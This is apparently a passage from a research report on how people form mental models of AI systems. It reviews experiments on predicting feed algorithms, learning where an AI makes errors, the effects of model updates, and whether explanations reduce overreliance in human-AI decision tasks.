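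A belief of this kind fails when the correlation behind it disappears. Suppose the algorithm ranks posts by likes and a user thinks it ranks them by views. If one post has 5,000 likes and 200,000 views, and another has 12 likes and 900 views, the user correctly expects the first to rank higher. But if an unpopular announcement has 300 likes and 900,000 views, and a joke has 4,000 likes and 60,000 views, the user expects the announcement to rank higher, and the algorithm puts the joke first. Only the posts differ between the two cases. On a set of posts where likes and views were unrelated, the user would do no better than guessing.

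In the experiment, likes and views always led to the same prediction, so participants could not have learned from the feedback which one mattered. Using extreme posts probably contributed to this, because a post in the top eighth for likes is very likely to have more views than one in the bottom eighth. The rule about posts 15 to 17 days old was even more fragile, because it depended on a coincidence in one collection of posts and would have been useless for the next month's posts.

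An earlier version of the study provides experimental evidence for this explanation. It included an algorithm that divided likes by views, which the researchers had classed as failing on compactness. Contrary to the theory, participants predicted it significantly better than chance. Many had described models unrelated to the ratio, so Popowski and colleagues simulated those models' accuracy and found that they could account for the unexpected result. They then ran a follow-up with posts chosen so that the correlations were absent, and participants' accuracy fell.

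The follow-up provides good evidence that people had been relying on correlated features, but it also complicates the main result. The researchers left the likes-views ratio out of the final experiment, partly because of its correlations and partly because an algorithm with two features was a borderline case for compactness. Both reasons are sensible, but the researchers chose the final set of algorithms after seeing which one had caused trouble, and that choice may partly explain the wide gap between the two groups. Testing borderline algorithms first would be a good way to challenge the theory.

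Outside social media, too, people can predict an algorithm well but explain it wrongly. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. A peak in a certain stretch of the curve meant class A and a valley there meant class B, and a coloured band was meant to show people where to look. Even when the band was in exactly the right place, only 14 of 51 people named peaks and valleys as the pattern, while 31 named something else, such as an overall trend. Across the study, some participants predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern.

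The written answers in both studies could underestimate what participants knew, because people can recognise a pattern without being able to describe it, as they often do with faces or grammar. Changing the cases, as Popowski and colleagues did in their follow-up, is a better test, because a person who has grasped the real rule will still predict correctly when the correlated features no longer help.

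### Beyond political posts

All 25 algorithms ranked political posts, which probably made the text-based ones easier to predict. When every post is about politics, a toxic one stands out by its tone, whereas in an ordinary feed the reader might attribute the ranking to a difference in topic. Popowski and colleagues expect the gap between qualifying and other algorithms to remain in a more varied feed, though with more noise. They haven't tested the theory in areas such as hiring, search or insurance, where people have different reasons for wanting to predict an algorithm.

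Few of the algorithms in the experiment resembled those that platforms use, which combine many signals and adapt to each user. The theory implies that platforms' algorithms will often be hard to predict because they aren't compact. Personalised feeds could be an exception, since "it picks what I like" is a single, familiar idea, but the experiment didn't include any.

Participants also had only about 20 minutes, and the algorithms stayed the same throughout. Real users have months to notice patterns and can learn from other people, which may help them work out an obscure idea. But platforms change their algorithms, and a user's own behaviour affects what they see next. In the design workshops reported in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), social media users had many folk theories but couldn't connect their own actions to what the platform showed them. Popowski's participants had a simpler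 problem because nothing they did changed the feed.

The experiment also didn't test whether people can predict an algorithm's errors. Participants scored a point for matching the algorithm, whether or not its ranking was good. The factual algorithm rated whether a post was written as a statement of fact, not whether it was true. If a platform used that rating to promote accurate information, a false claim in the neutral style of a news report could rank near the top. A user who thought the feed ranked true posts higher could predict most of its rankings and still believe the false claim.

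## Experiments in which people learn where a system fails

A person who assumes that a system always measures its target can predict its ordinary output well and still fail to predict any of its mistakes. Other experiments test whether people can learn to predict those mistakes. In most of them, the system recommends an answer, the person accepts or overrides it, and the person's pay depends on the result.

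### Why failures can matter more than accuracy

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe a person's mental model of a system's reliability as a function:

*m: x → {T, F}*

Here *x* is an input, such as a patient's record. The function gives T if the person trusts the system to handle that input correctly and F if not. The ideal *m* gives F exactly where the person should step in. It doesn't describe how the system works or even predict what it will answer.

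Here is an example with invented numbers. System A is right in 90% of cases, and all its errors fall within a recognisable 15% of cases. A person who is right 95% of the time takes over that 15% and leaves the rest to the system, which makes no mistakes there. The team's accuracy is

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.9925, or 99.25%.

System B is right in 95% of cases, but its errors are scattered, so the person can't tell when to step in. Since the person is also right 95% of the time, the team is right 95% of the time however they divide the work. Over 10,000 cases, the team with System B makes 500 mistakes, compared with 75 for the team with the less accurate system.

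System A is better than System B only if the person learns its error boundary. If they recognise only half of the troublesome 15% and trust the system on the other half, where it is right a third of the time, the team's accuracy is about 94.6%, slightly worse than with System B. Too much caution reduces accuracy less. Someone who handles 40% of cases themselves, including all the troublesome ones, still reaches 98% but does far more work. The person also has to be better than the system at the cases they take, because if they too were right in only a third of the troublesome cases, they would gain nothing by stepping in.

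### Simple errors are easier to learn

Bansal and colleagues used an online game set on an assembly line to test how people learn an AI's error boundary. An AI called Marvin labels objects of different shapes, colours and sizes as defective or not. The player can accept each label or press a "compute" button, which always finds the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, so accepting makes money on average only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

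The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so nobody could learn to do the task without help. Players could earn money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong. Each condition had 25 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. That probably also removed some who tried and failed, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

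On average, players came closer to perfect play as the game went on. One player's Marvin failed on every small circle. She learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override it on those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, she worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before round 45, although the rule used only two of the three features she could see. Few users of real systems get such quick and reliable feedback.

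Players did better when a single rule, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They did worse when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

Scores rose when a single rule named more features, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific. If every feature has two equally common values, "small circle" covers a quarter of the objects and "small red circle" covers an eighth. A player who never discovers the longer rule may therefore meet fewer errors, so scores could rise even if the rule is harder to find. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) do say, in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, that people find rules with fewer features easier to learn.

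### Consistent and random errors

In those games, Marvin failed on every object that fitted the rule and on no others. In two less consistent versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, but still never on the rest. Players' decisions improved over time in both, although many were slow to trust Marvin when it was right.

In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of those that didn't. Players hardly improved, and the share who made the right choice stayed close to half. Someone who knew the rule and followed it would have been right about 85% of the time, so the unpredictable errors don't fully explain the players' poor results.

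The payments may be part of the reason. When Marvin never failed outside the rule, accepting a label there earned 4 cents. When it failed on 15% of those labels, accepting one earned only 1 cent on average, since 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1. Players therefore had much less to gain from learning which labels to trust, though overriding the others was still well worthwhile.

Errors can also look random because the person and the system have different information. Two cases may look identical to the user but differ in the system's input, so the user can't see why the system succeeds on one and fails on the other. For example, the drowsiness alarm's false alarms can seem random to a driver who doesn't know that it measures eyelid closure.

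### When an update moves the errors

An error boundary that someone has learned can become a liability when the system changes. Suppose a new version of System A is right in 95% of cases instead of 90%, but all its errors now fall among the cases that the person had learned to trust. The person still takes over the old 15%, so the team's accuracy is

0.15 × 0.95 + 0.80 = 0.9425, or 94.25%.

The system makes half as many errors as before, but the team makes more than seven times as many.

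Bansal and colleagues tested updates to Marvin in the assembly-line game. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 rounds and 85% for the next 75. For some players, the new version failed only on objects that the old one had also got wrong. If the old version had failed on blue squares, for example, the new one might fail only on small blue squares. For other players, the new version failed on objects that the old one had got right.

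Players did better after an update that introduced no new kinds of error. When an update did introduce new kinds of error, they did worse than players whose Marvin never improved. Their scores fell at the update, then settled as they learned where Marvin now failed. The harm was partly temporary, but these players received feedback on every decision, so people at work might take much longer to recover.

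The researchers measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. To see how compatible ordinary updates are, they trained models on 200 records and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, loan repayment and deaths in hospital. The models trained on more data were more accurate, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%.

A high compatibility score doesn't guarantee a safe update, though, because the harm to a particular user depends on whether the new errors fall inside the part of *m* marked T. The new version of System A keeps 85 of every 90 correct answers, a compatibility of 94%, but still does great damage because every new error falls where the person trusts the system.

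Developers can reduce new errors by changing how they train the system. Training normally minimises a loss, *L*, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, propose adding a penalty for new errors:

*L<sub>c</sub> = L + λD*

*D* equals the ordinary loss on cases that the old version got right and zero on the others. Developers choose *λ*, which sets how much extra those cases count. In the researchers' simulations, an update could be somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility sometimes reduced accuracy a lot.

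Telling users what has changed might also help. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how an update has changed a system's reasoning. The problem is worst for people who know the old version well and are confident in it. Designers also can't count on users to notice when an update makes a system worse. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that people often keep trusting a system after an update reduces its performance.

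### What people assume before they see any errors

The assembly-line players started with no idea of where Marvin was likely to fail. People usually do have expectations, and when they judge another person, it is natural to start by assuming that a question they find hard is probably hard for that person too. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people judge AI in the same way.

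Researchers gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the people. Two-thirds of participants saw the true scores after each set.

Those who never saw the scores expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 and an AI to beat them by 3.0. To find out how people arrived at their estimates, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which a score depends on a person's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. They compared three possibilities:

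- The participant assumes that the other party has the same ability and finds the same questions hard.
- The participant starts from their own ability, adjusts it up or down, and assumes that the same questions are hard.
- The participant judges the other party's ability and difficulties separately from their own.

The second possibility best predicted how people judged other people, and the third best predicted how they judged AI. The first predicted both judgments less accurately than random guessing. But the third predicted judgments of AI only slightly better than the second, so the study gives stronger evidence that people don't assume an AI is like themselves than that they ignore their own ability altogether. Kelly and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people did base their first estimates of an AI on their own abilities.

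Participants expected an AI that did well on one topic to do well on the others. They expected this much less of people, even though the true scores of people and AI varied across topics in similar ways. Participants learned some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses from the scores, but after four sets on each topic, their estimates for different topics were still too close together. Someone who thinks a system is about equally good at everything has little reason to look for an error boundary.

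A newer study supports this finding. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks, but participants carried their expectations from one task to the next. Someone who rated the AI 10 points higher than another participant did at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

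Participants also seemed to learn slowly within each task. The researchers compared their estimates with a Bayesian benchmark, which gives the estimate that a perfectly consistent person would reach:

*p = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)*

Here *p₀* is the person's starting estimate, *c* and *f* are the numbers of successes and failures they have seen, and *S* is the weight of their starting estimate, measured as a number of imagined past cases. If someone starts at 80% with a weight of 10 and then sees one failure, the benchmark falls to 8/11, or about 73%. On average, participants' estimates moved about half as far as the benchmark, which would put this person at about 76%.

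That average was misleading. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of estimates didn't change at all after feedback. When estimates did change, they moved almost as far as the benchmark, so the typical participant wasn't making a small adjustment each time. People were more likely to change an estimate when the result was far from what they expected. It is unclear how many of the unchanged answers came from people who learned nothing, since some may have changed their minds slightly and still given the same round number.

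These studies measured how often people expected an AI to be right. A person could estimate the AI's accuracy perfectly and still not know which cases it would get wrong.

### Errors in translations and diagrams

Marvin's labels were either right or wrong, but a translation can be wrong in many ways, some of which may not matter to the user. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) had 45 people listen to passages in French and gave them a machine translation of each sentence into English. Participants could pay to replace any sentence with a professional translation. A separate program then used the English text to answer a question, and participants earned points if the answer was correct. They did best by replacing only the sentences whose errors would lead to a wrong answer.

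As in the assembly-line game, participants generally improved with practice, but this depended on how well they knew French. Those with fluent or intermediate French got better at choosing sentences over the 16 questions, while those with only basic French tended to ask for more and more replacements. Experience alone didn't teach the basic French speakers where the system failed, perhaps because they couldn't compare the translation with what they heard.

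Some errors were also much easier to learn than others. Participants quickly learned to watch for incomplete or unnatural English and for errors caused by unclear or similar sounds. They had the most trouble with errors related to the topic, even though the system was worse at translating passages about sport than about science. Awkward wording is visible in the translation itself, but to learn which topics cause errors, a user has to sort the passages by subject and remember how each one turned out. A user who relies on awkward wording to spot errors will miss those in fluent sentences.

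Highlighting likely errors raised the accuracy of participants' answers from about 65% to 70%, but their average score fell from 46.9 to 38.5 because they replaced too many highlighted sentences. The highlights helped them correct translations but may not have taught them where the system fails. Only 15 people used each version of the interface, so the exact differences are uncertain. The researchers also chose the passages so that 11 of the 16 contained an error that led to a wrong answer, a much higher rate than most users would tolerate.

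*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people lose more confidence in an AI when it fails at something easy. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

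| Failures seen out of ten | Average bid | Value of a try at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is 50 cents multiplied by the share of diagrams the tool got right. It falls by 20 cents from top to bottom, while the average bid falls by only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted they would do as well as the examples, so low bids aren't necessarily a mistake. Still, the number of failures affected their bids much less than the success rates alone would suggest.

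Bids averaged 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, which wasn't a significant difference. Anthis and colleagues suggest that whether people can see a clear pattern in the failures may matter more than whether the failures match their expectations. Their suggestion fits the earlier finding that consistent errors are easier to learn, but both patterns in this experiment were easy to see, and the researchers haven't yet tested one that is harder to see.

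The study also doesn't establish whether people learned the error boundary. Someone who had learned it would bid high for the kinds of diagram the tool could draw and low for the others. But the main comparison averages these bids, so two people with very different ideas of where the tool fails could have the same average.

### Telling people where a system fails

People learn an unusual error boundary slowly from experience, so it may be better to explain it to them. A research programme on explainable AI, funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), included a direct test of this. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which players of the strategy game StarCraft II worked with an AI helper that the researchers had sabotaged. In about a third of the waves of enemies, the helper stopped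 attacking and only moved towards them.

Each planted failure had a definite cause. For example, the helper might fail whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Few players would think to check whether a number was odd, but the rule is easy to follow once someone explains it. Participants played alone, then with the helper, and then again after studying explanations of what led to its actions in recorded games.

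After the explanations, participants had better mental models and better results. They used the helper more when it would do well and less when it would fail. Some also worked around its failures by moving their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left. A person can use the function *m* only to decide whether to trust the system on a given input, but these players changed the input so that they could trust the system.

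Practice could explain some of the improvement, since the explanations came late in the study. But the researchers found no evidence that participants improved significantly without them. The test was also easier than most real cases, because the researchers had planted failures that followed consistent rules.

Even so, some participants held on to wrong beliefs. Several decided the helper was terrible and were reluctant to use it at all, although it worked in about two-thirds of the waves. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the helper as if it were a person, and one said it was "scared of the big enemies". Clear contrasts between good and bad performance helped correct these beliefs.

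Earlier, the same programme had trouble with an AI that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves around a board and avoids enemies. The AI seemed to hide from enemies and dodge them at the last moment, but it played worse when the researchers removed an enemy, which should have made the game easier. It had apparently learned to use the enemies' positions to decide where to go next. This worked on the usual board, where observers could easily mistake it for strategy.

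Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an interface that showed how well the Amidar AI was performing and how well it would perform on slightly altered boards. In a study of only 18 participants, those who saw the explanations gave the system an average acceptance rating of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the others, but they were only slightly better at predicting how well the AI would do. Explanations can apparently make people more willing to accept a system without giving them a much better idea of when it will fail.

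Teaching people where a language model fails can seem to work or not, depending on how researchers measure the result. Mozannar and colleagues taught people about the failures of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and found that the lesson didn't help them answer more questions correctly with the model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, repeated the lesson with 20 people but asked them only whether they would use the model for each question. After the lesson, 18 of them were better at predicting when it would fail. Both results could be right, because someone who knows that the model will fail on a question may not be able to answer it either.

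Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding which failures are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fall within a pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. For the drowsiness alarm, 42 of the 65 errors occur in low sun, a coverage of 65%. The alarm is right in 68 low-sun intervals, so the error ratio is 42/68, or 0.62. This is above the researchers' threshold of 0.5, so by their standard drivers should learn about low sun.

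The lesson made some predictions worse. Participants' accuracy at predicting the model's failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses to questions that the descriptions didn't clearly fit. The descriptions came from an earlier program, whose output was often imprecise. A vague warning is hard to use because people can't easily recognise the cases it covers.

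## Experiments that test explanations

The StarCraft II players learned about failures that researchers had planted. Most explanations describe how a system normally reaches its answers, so people have to work out the failures for themselves. Such an explanation helps only if it improves a person's mental model and the better model leads to better decisions. Experiments have found good evidence that explanations can improve mental models, but much weaker evidence that decisions improve as a result.

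### Fifteen extra minutes of teaching

Kulesza and colleagues looked at both steps in their 2012 music recommender study. For five days, 62 people used an internet radio program that they could steer by rating songs or asking for more of a certain kind of music. Thirty had the extra 15-minute lesson on how the program worked internally, and the other 32 had only the basic tutorial.

The lesson clearly improved people's mental models. Scores on the comprehension test could run from −24, for someone always confident and always wrong, to +24. The published results imply that the lesson raised scores by about 0.8 standard deviations at first and by nearly 1 five days later. (With a gap of one standard deviation, the average person in the higher group beats about 84% of the lower group.)

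Neither group's average score changed significantly over five days of use. But people who had not taken the lesson became more confident in their understanding. Their average self-rating rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as that of people who had taken it.

The evidence on decisions is less encouraging. Only the listener can judge a playlist, so the study measured people's satisfaction, which didn't differ significantly between the two groups. People whose comprehension scores rose most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the program had been worth the effort, but the increase in scores explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. Some of the increases may also have been noise, because the test had only six questions and the average scores hardly changed. Satisfaction was also a poor measure of how well people could control the program, because its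 library held only about 5,300 artists and even people who understood the program well couldn't make it play music outside that library.

### Soundness and completeness

In their 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues varied how sound and how complete the explanation was. Their new recommender found listeners with similar tastes, took artists those listeners liked, and chose songs with 100 decision trees, each a chain of questions about features such as loudness and tempo. The soundest explanation showed a sample of the real trees. A less sound one replaced them with a single tree that imitated their results, and the least sound used a tree with only one question. More complete explanations showed more of the similar listeners and added information such as a diagram of the whole process.

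Seventeen people each received one of four combinations. The researchers scored their mental models by counting correct statements about the program and subtracting incorrect ones.

| Soundness | Completeness | Mental models | Trust in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Mostly high |
| Low | High | Second-highest average | The three lowest ratings |
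| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores | Mixed |
| High | Low | Among the worst | Higher than with low soundness |

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, but that very unsound explanations lose people's trust. One participant couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing in the explanation. With only four or five people in each group, the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The scoring also favoured complete explanations because they contained more correct information for people to repeat.

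Every participant had a complete list of the program's inputs, but at some point each assumed that the program used something that wasn't on it, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One woman had read the list several times before she asked whether the computer had access to the lyrics. People may treat a list of inputs as a set of examples, so an interface that displays what a system measures may also have to state what the system doesn't measure.

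### The mental load of an explanation

A fuller explanation also takes more effort to use. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effort with a simple game. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, controlled a tank and chose what to attack in each of 14 turns. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, were divided into four groups:

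- One group saw no explanation.
- One saw heat maps of the parts of the game that most affected the agent's calculations.
- One saw bars for the gains and losses that the agent expected from each possible attack.
- One saw both the maps and the bars.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Only the group that saw both explanations did significantly better than the group that saw none. Based on the published figures, the difference was about 23 points, or 0.7 standard deviations, on a scale where 100 meant describing all the basic ideas.

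People who saw bars, with or without maps, rated the task 0.54 standard deviations more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps. Those who saw both also felt more rushed than the separate effects of bars and maps would add up to.

This load may have affected how well people predicted the agent. Before each turn, participants guessed what the agent would attack. In three of the 14 turns, people who had seen both explanations were the least accurate and people who had seen none were the most accurate. In one of those turns, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. One participant without explanations gave that reason for a correct guess, while one with both tried to combine several factors and guessed wrong. Some of the 14 turns would show this pattern by chance, so this is only weak evidence that the explanations made predictions worse.

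In other turns, the bars helped. Most people expected the agent to defend a friendly city from an enemy tank, but it attacked enemy tanks only when there was no other enemy to attack. People who had seen the bars were better at predicting this. The bars also helped a few people notice a flaw. During training, the agent had sometimes made random moves that hit its own side, and its predictions still included such losses after the random moves had stopped. Only eight participants described this flaw, and all of them had seen the bars.

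### When a visible model makes mistakes harder to notice

An explanation can help people predict what a system will do and still make them worse at correcting its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, nearly all with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model's formula used either two of these facts or all eight, and only some people could see the formula. The researchers chose apartments for which the two formulas nearly always gave the same prediction.

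The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then applied a fixed adjustment. In the first experiment, people who could see this formula predicted the model's output much better than the other groups did, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price.

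The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that much for them. People who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which used prices typical of the whole United States. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

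Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because participants had to predict the model's output before giving their own price. People who could see the formula correctly predicted a high figure and then stayed close to it. Those who couldn't see it had a worse mental model, because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, but their lower prediction led them to a more sensible price.

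In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw any model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. The fourth experiment left out the question about the model's output, but people who could see the formula were again worse at correcting that output, by about 0.35 standard deviations, so staying close to an earlier guess can't fully explain the effect. When people saw a message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, they corrected the price more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

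In this model, the number of bathrooms is an input proxy because it usually rises with a home's value. The researchers could see from the formula that extra bathrooms would make the model's estimate wrong, and they chose the unusual apartments for that reason. Participants had the same formula but mostly didn't see the problem, probably because they were trying to price apartments and not to find faults in the model. Knowing what a system measures may help people only if they also notice when the proxy fails.

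### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether experiments in which people predict an AI's answers are a good guide to how explanations work in use. They call this prediction a "proxy task" (unrelated to proxy variables) because researchers use it as a substitute for the real task of making decisions with the AI.

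Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. One group of participants predicted the AI's answers, and another group judged the meals with the AI's advice.

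| | Predicting the AI | Deciding with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 183 | 102, of whom 65 saw explanations |
| Accuracy with similar meals | 64% | 78% when the AI was right, 63% when it was wrong |
| Accuracy with ingredient lists | 64% | 81% when the AI was right, 48% when it was wrong |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |

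In the prediction task, the two explanations seemed equally good. But people making decisions caught more of the AI's errors with the similar meals, even though most preferred the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict an AI, but can ignore it when they are only making a decision. The study shows that a prediction test can miss an important difference between explanations. It doesn't show whether people who predict an AI well also make good decisions with its help, because different people did the two tasks.

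People who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's recommendations and 46% for those who had no AI. The benefit of explanations is uncertain because only 19 people saw recommendations alone, and the analysis treated each of their answers as independent. Even with explanations, people did no better on average than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

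### Explanations that make checking cheap

One reply to these results is that people ignore explanations when checking them is too much work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path carefully could find the mistake.

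The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. In the first study, 340 people saw either the AI's suggested exit alone or the exit with the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes by an estimated 1.74 in the units of the statistical model (95% range 0.89 to 2.76). In easy mazes, the estimated reduction was only 0.16 (95% range −1.68 to 2.17). The researchers interpret this as no difference, but the data would also fit an effect as large as the one in the hardest mazes.

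The other studies changed the cost or the benefit of checking:

- Written directions, such as "left, up, right", led to more overreliance than a highlighted path in both medium and hard mazes. They seemed to be no better than having no explanation.
- In hard mazes, the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.
- People relied on the AI too much less often when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

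In the last study, people could choose to do a maze alone or accept lower pay to get the AI's help. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), they valued the help more when the maze was harder and the explanation simpler.

The theory behind these studies is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. In a simplified version, where a person who finds an error can then correct it, checking is worthwhile when

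*chance of an error × gain from correcting it > cost of checking*

If an AI is wrong 20% of the time, a person should spend at most 10 cents' worth of effort checking its answer for a 50-cent reward, and at most 0.2 cents' worth for a 1-cent reward. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, the 50-cent reward would justify only 0.5 cents' worth of effort. Checking a more accurate AI is therefore less worthwhile unless the stakes are higher or the explanation makes errors easier to see.

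The maze studies are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but they don't show that people learned where the AI fails. The researchers spread the AI's errors across short, medium and long solutions so that there would be no pattern to notice. Participants improved by checking individual answers, so they would still have needed to check any new answer.

Mazes are also unusually easy to check, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer is right. Few explanations can prove an answer this way. For example, a drowsiness alarm may correctly report narrowed eyelids, but that doesn't prove the driver is drowsy.

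*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) adds that an explanation has to contain useful information the person lacks. It reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people judged texts with an AI's help. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts, but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained hardly any relevant information people hadn't already worked out themselves.

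### The average effect

Experiments have produced inconsistent results on whether explanations improve performance, so Haag (2024) combined them statistically in a meta-analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*. A larger, more recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that people perform better with an AI's output and explanations than with no AI, but only slightly better than with the output alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies.

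Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a more favourable result for generative AI. Their meta-analysis uses AI agents to find studies and extract the results. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average, and this gain was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation.

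The two results don't necessarily conflict. AutoAnalysis compares people who have AI with people who don't, and looks at whether the gain was larger in experiments where the AI explained itself. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, such as the task or the quality of the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to give two groups the same AI and explain it to only one of them. The best current estimate from that comparison is a small average benefit.

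That average covers very different outcomes, from the maze path that eliminated overreliance to the price formula that made errors harder to correct. Explanations may also help in ways that most studies don't measure. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which experts could make a prediction themselves or leave it to an AI. Those who received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, which is partly why they delegated more often and more effectively.

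### Limits of the designs

These experiments assigned people to explanations at random, so they can show that an explanation changed people's decisions, but not so easily that it did so by improving their mental models. In the maze studies, explanations reduced overreliance without giving people a pattern to learn. In some of the apartment studies, they improved people's predictions of the model but made its largest errors harder to correct. To find out how understanding affects decisions, researchers have to measure both in the same people.

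Measuring understanding can also change how people behave. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 more people to think aloud while judging the meals. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, the opposite of what most people had preferred when making the same decisions silently. The researchers suspect that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations, as the prediction task had. In the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, asking people to predict the model's output also seemed to influence the prices they gave next.

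Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn from mistakes. Maze participants received feedback during training but not in the main task, and users of the 2012 music recommender never found out whether their answers to the comprehension questions were correct. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task. Explanations might become more useful once people have seen the system fail a few times, or people might stop reading them after the first week.

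A more serious limit for this report is that none of the decision tasks involved an outcome proxy. Participants estimated apartment sale prices with a model that predicted sale prices, and judged the fat content of food with an AI that judged fat content. If a doctor judged medical need using a hospital system that predicted the cost of care, a completely sound explanation of the predicted cost could make the doctor more confident in the wrong quantity.

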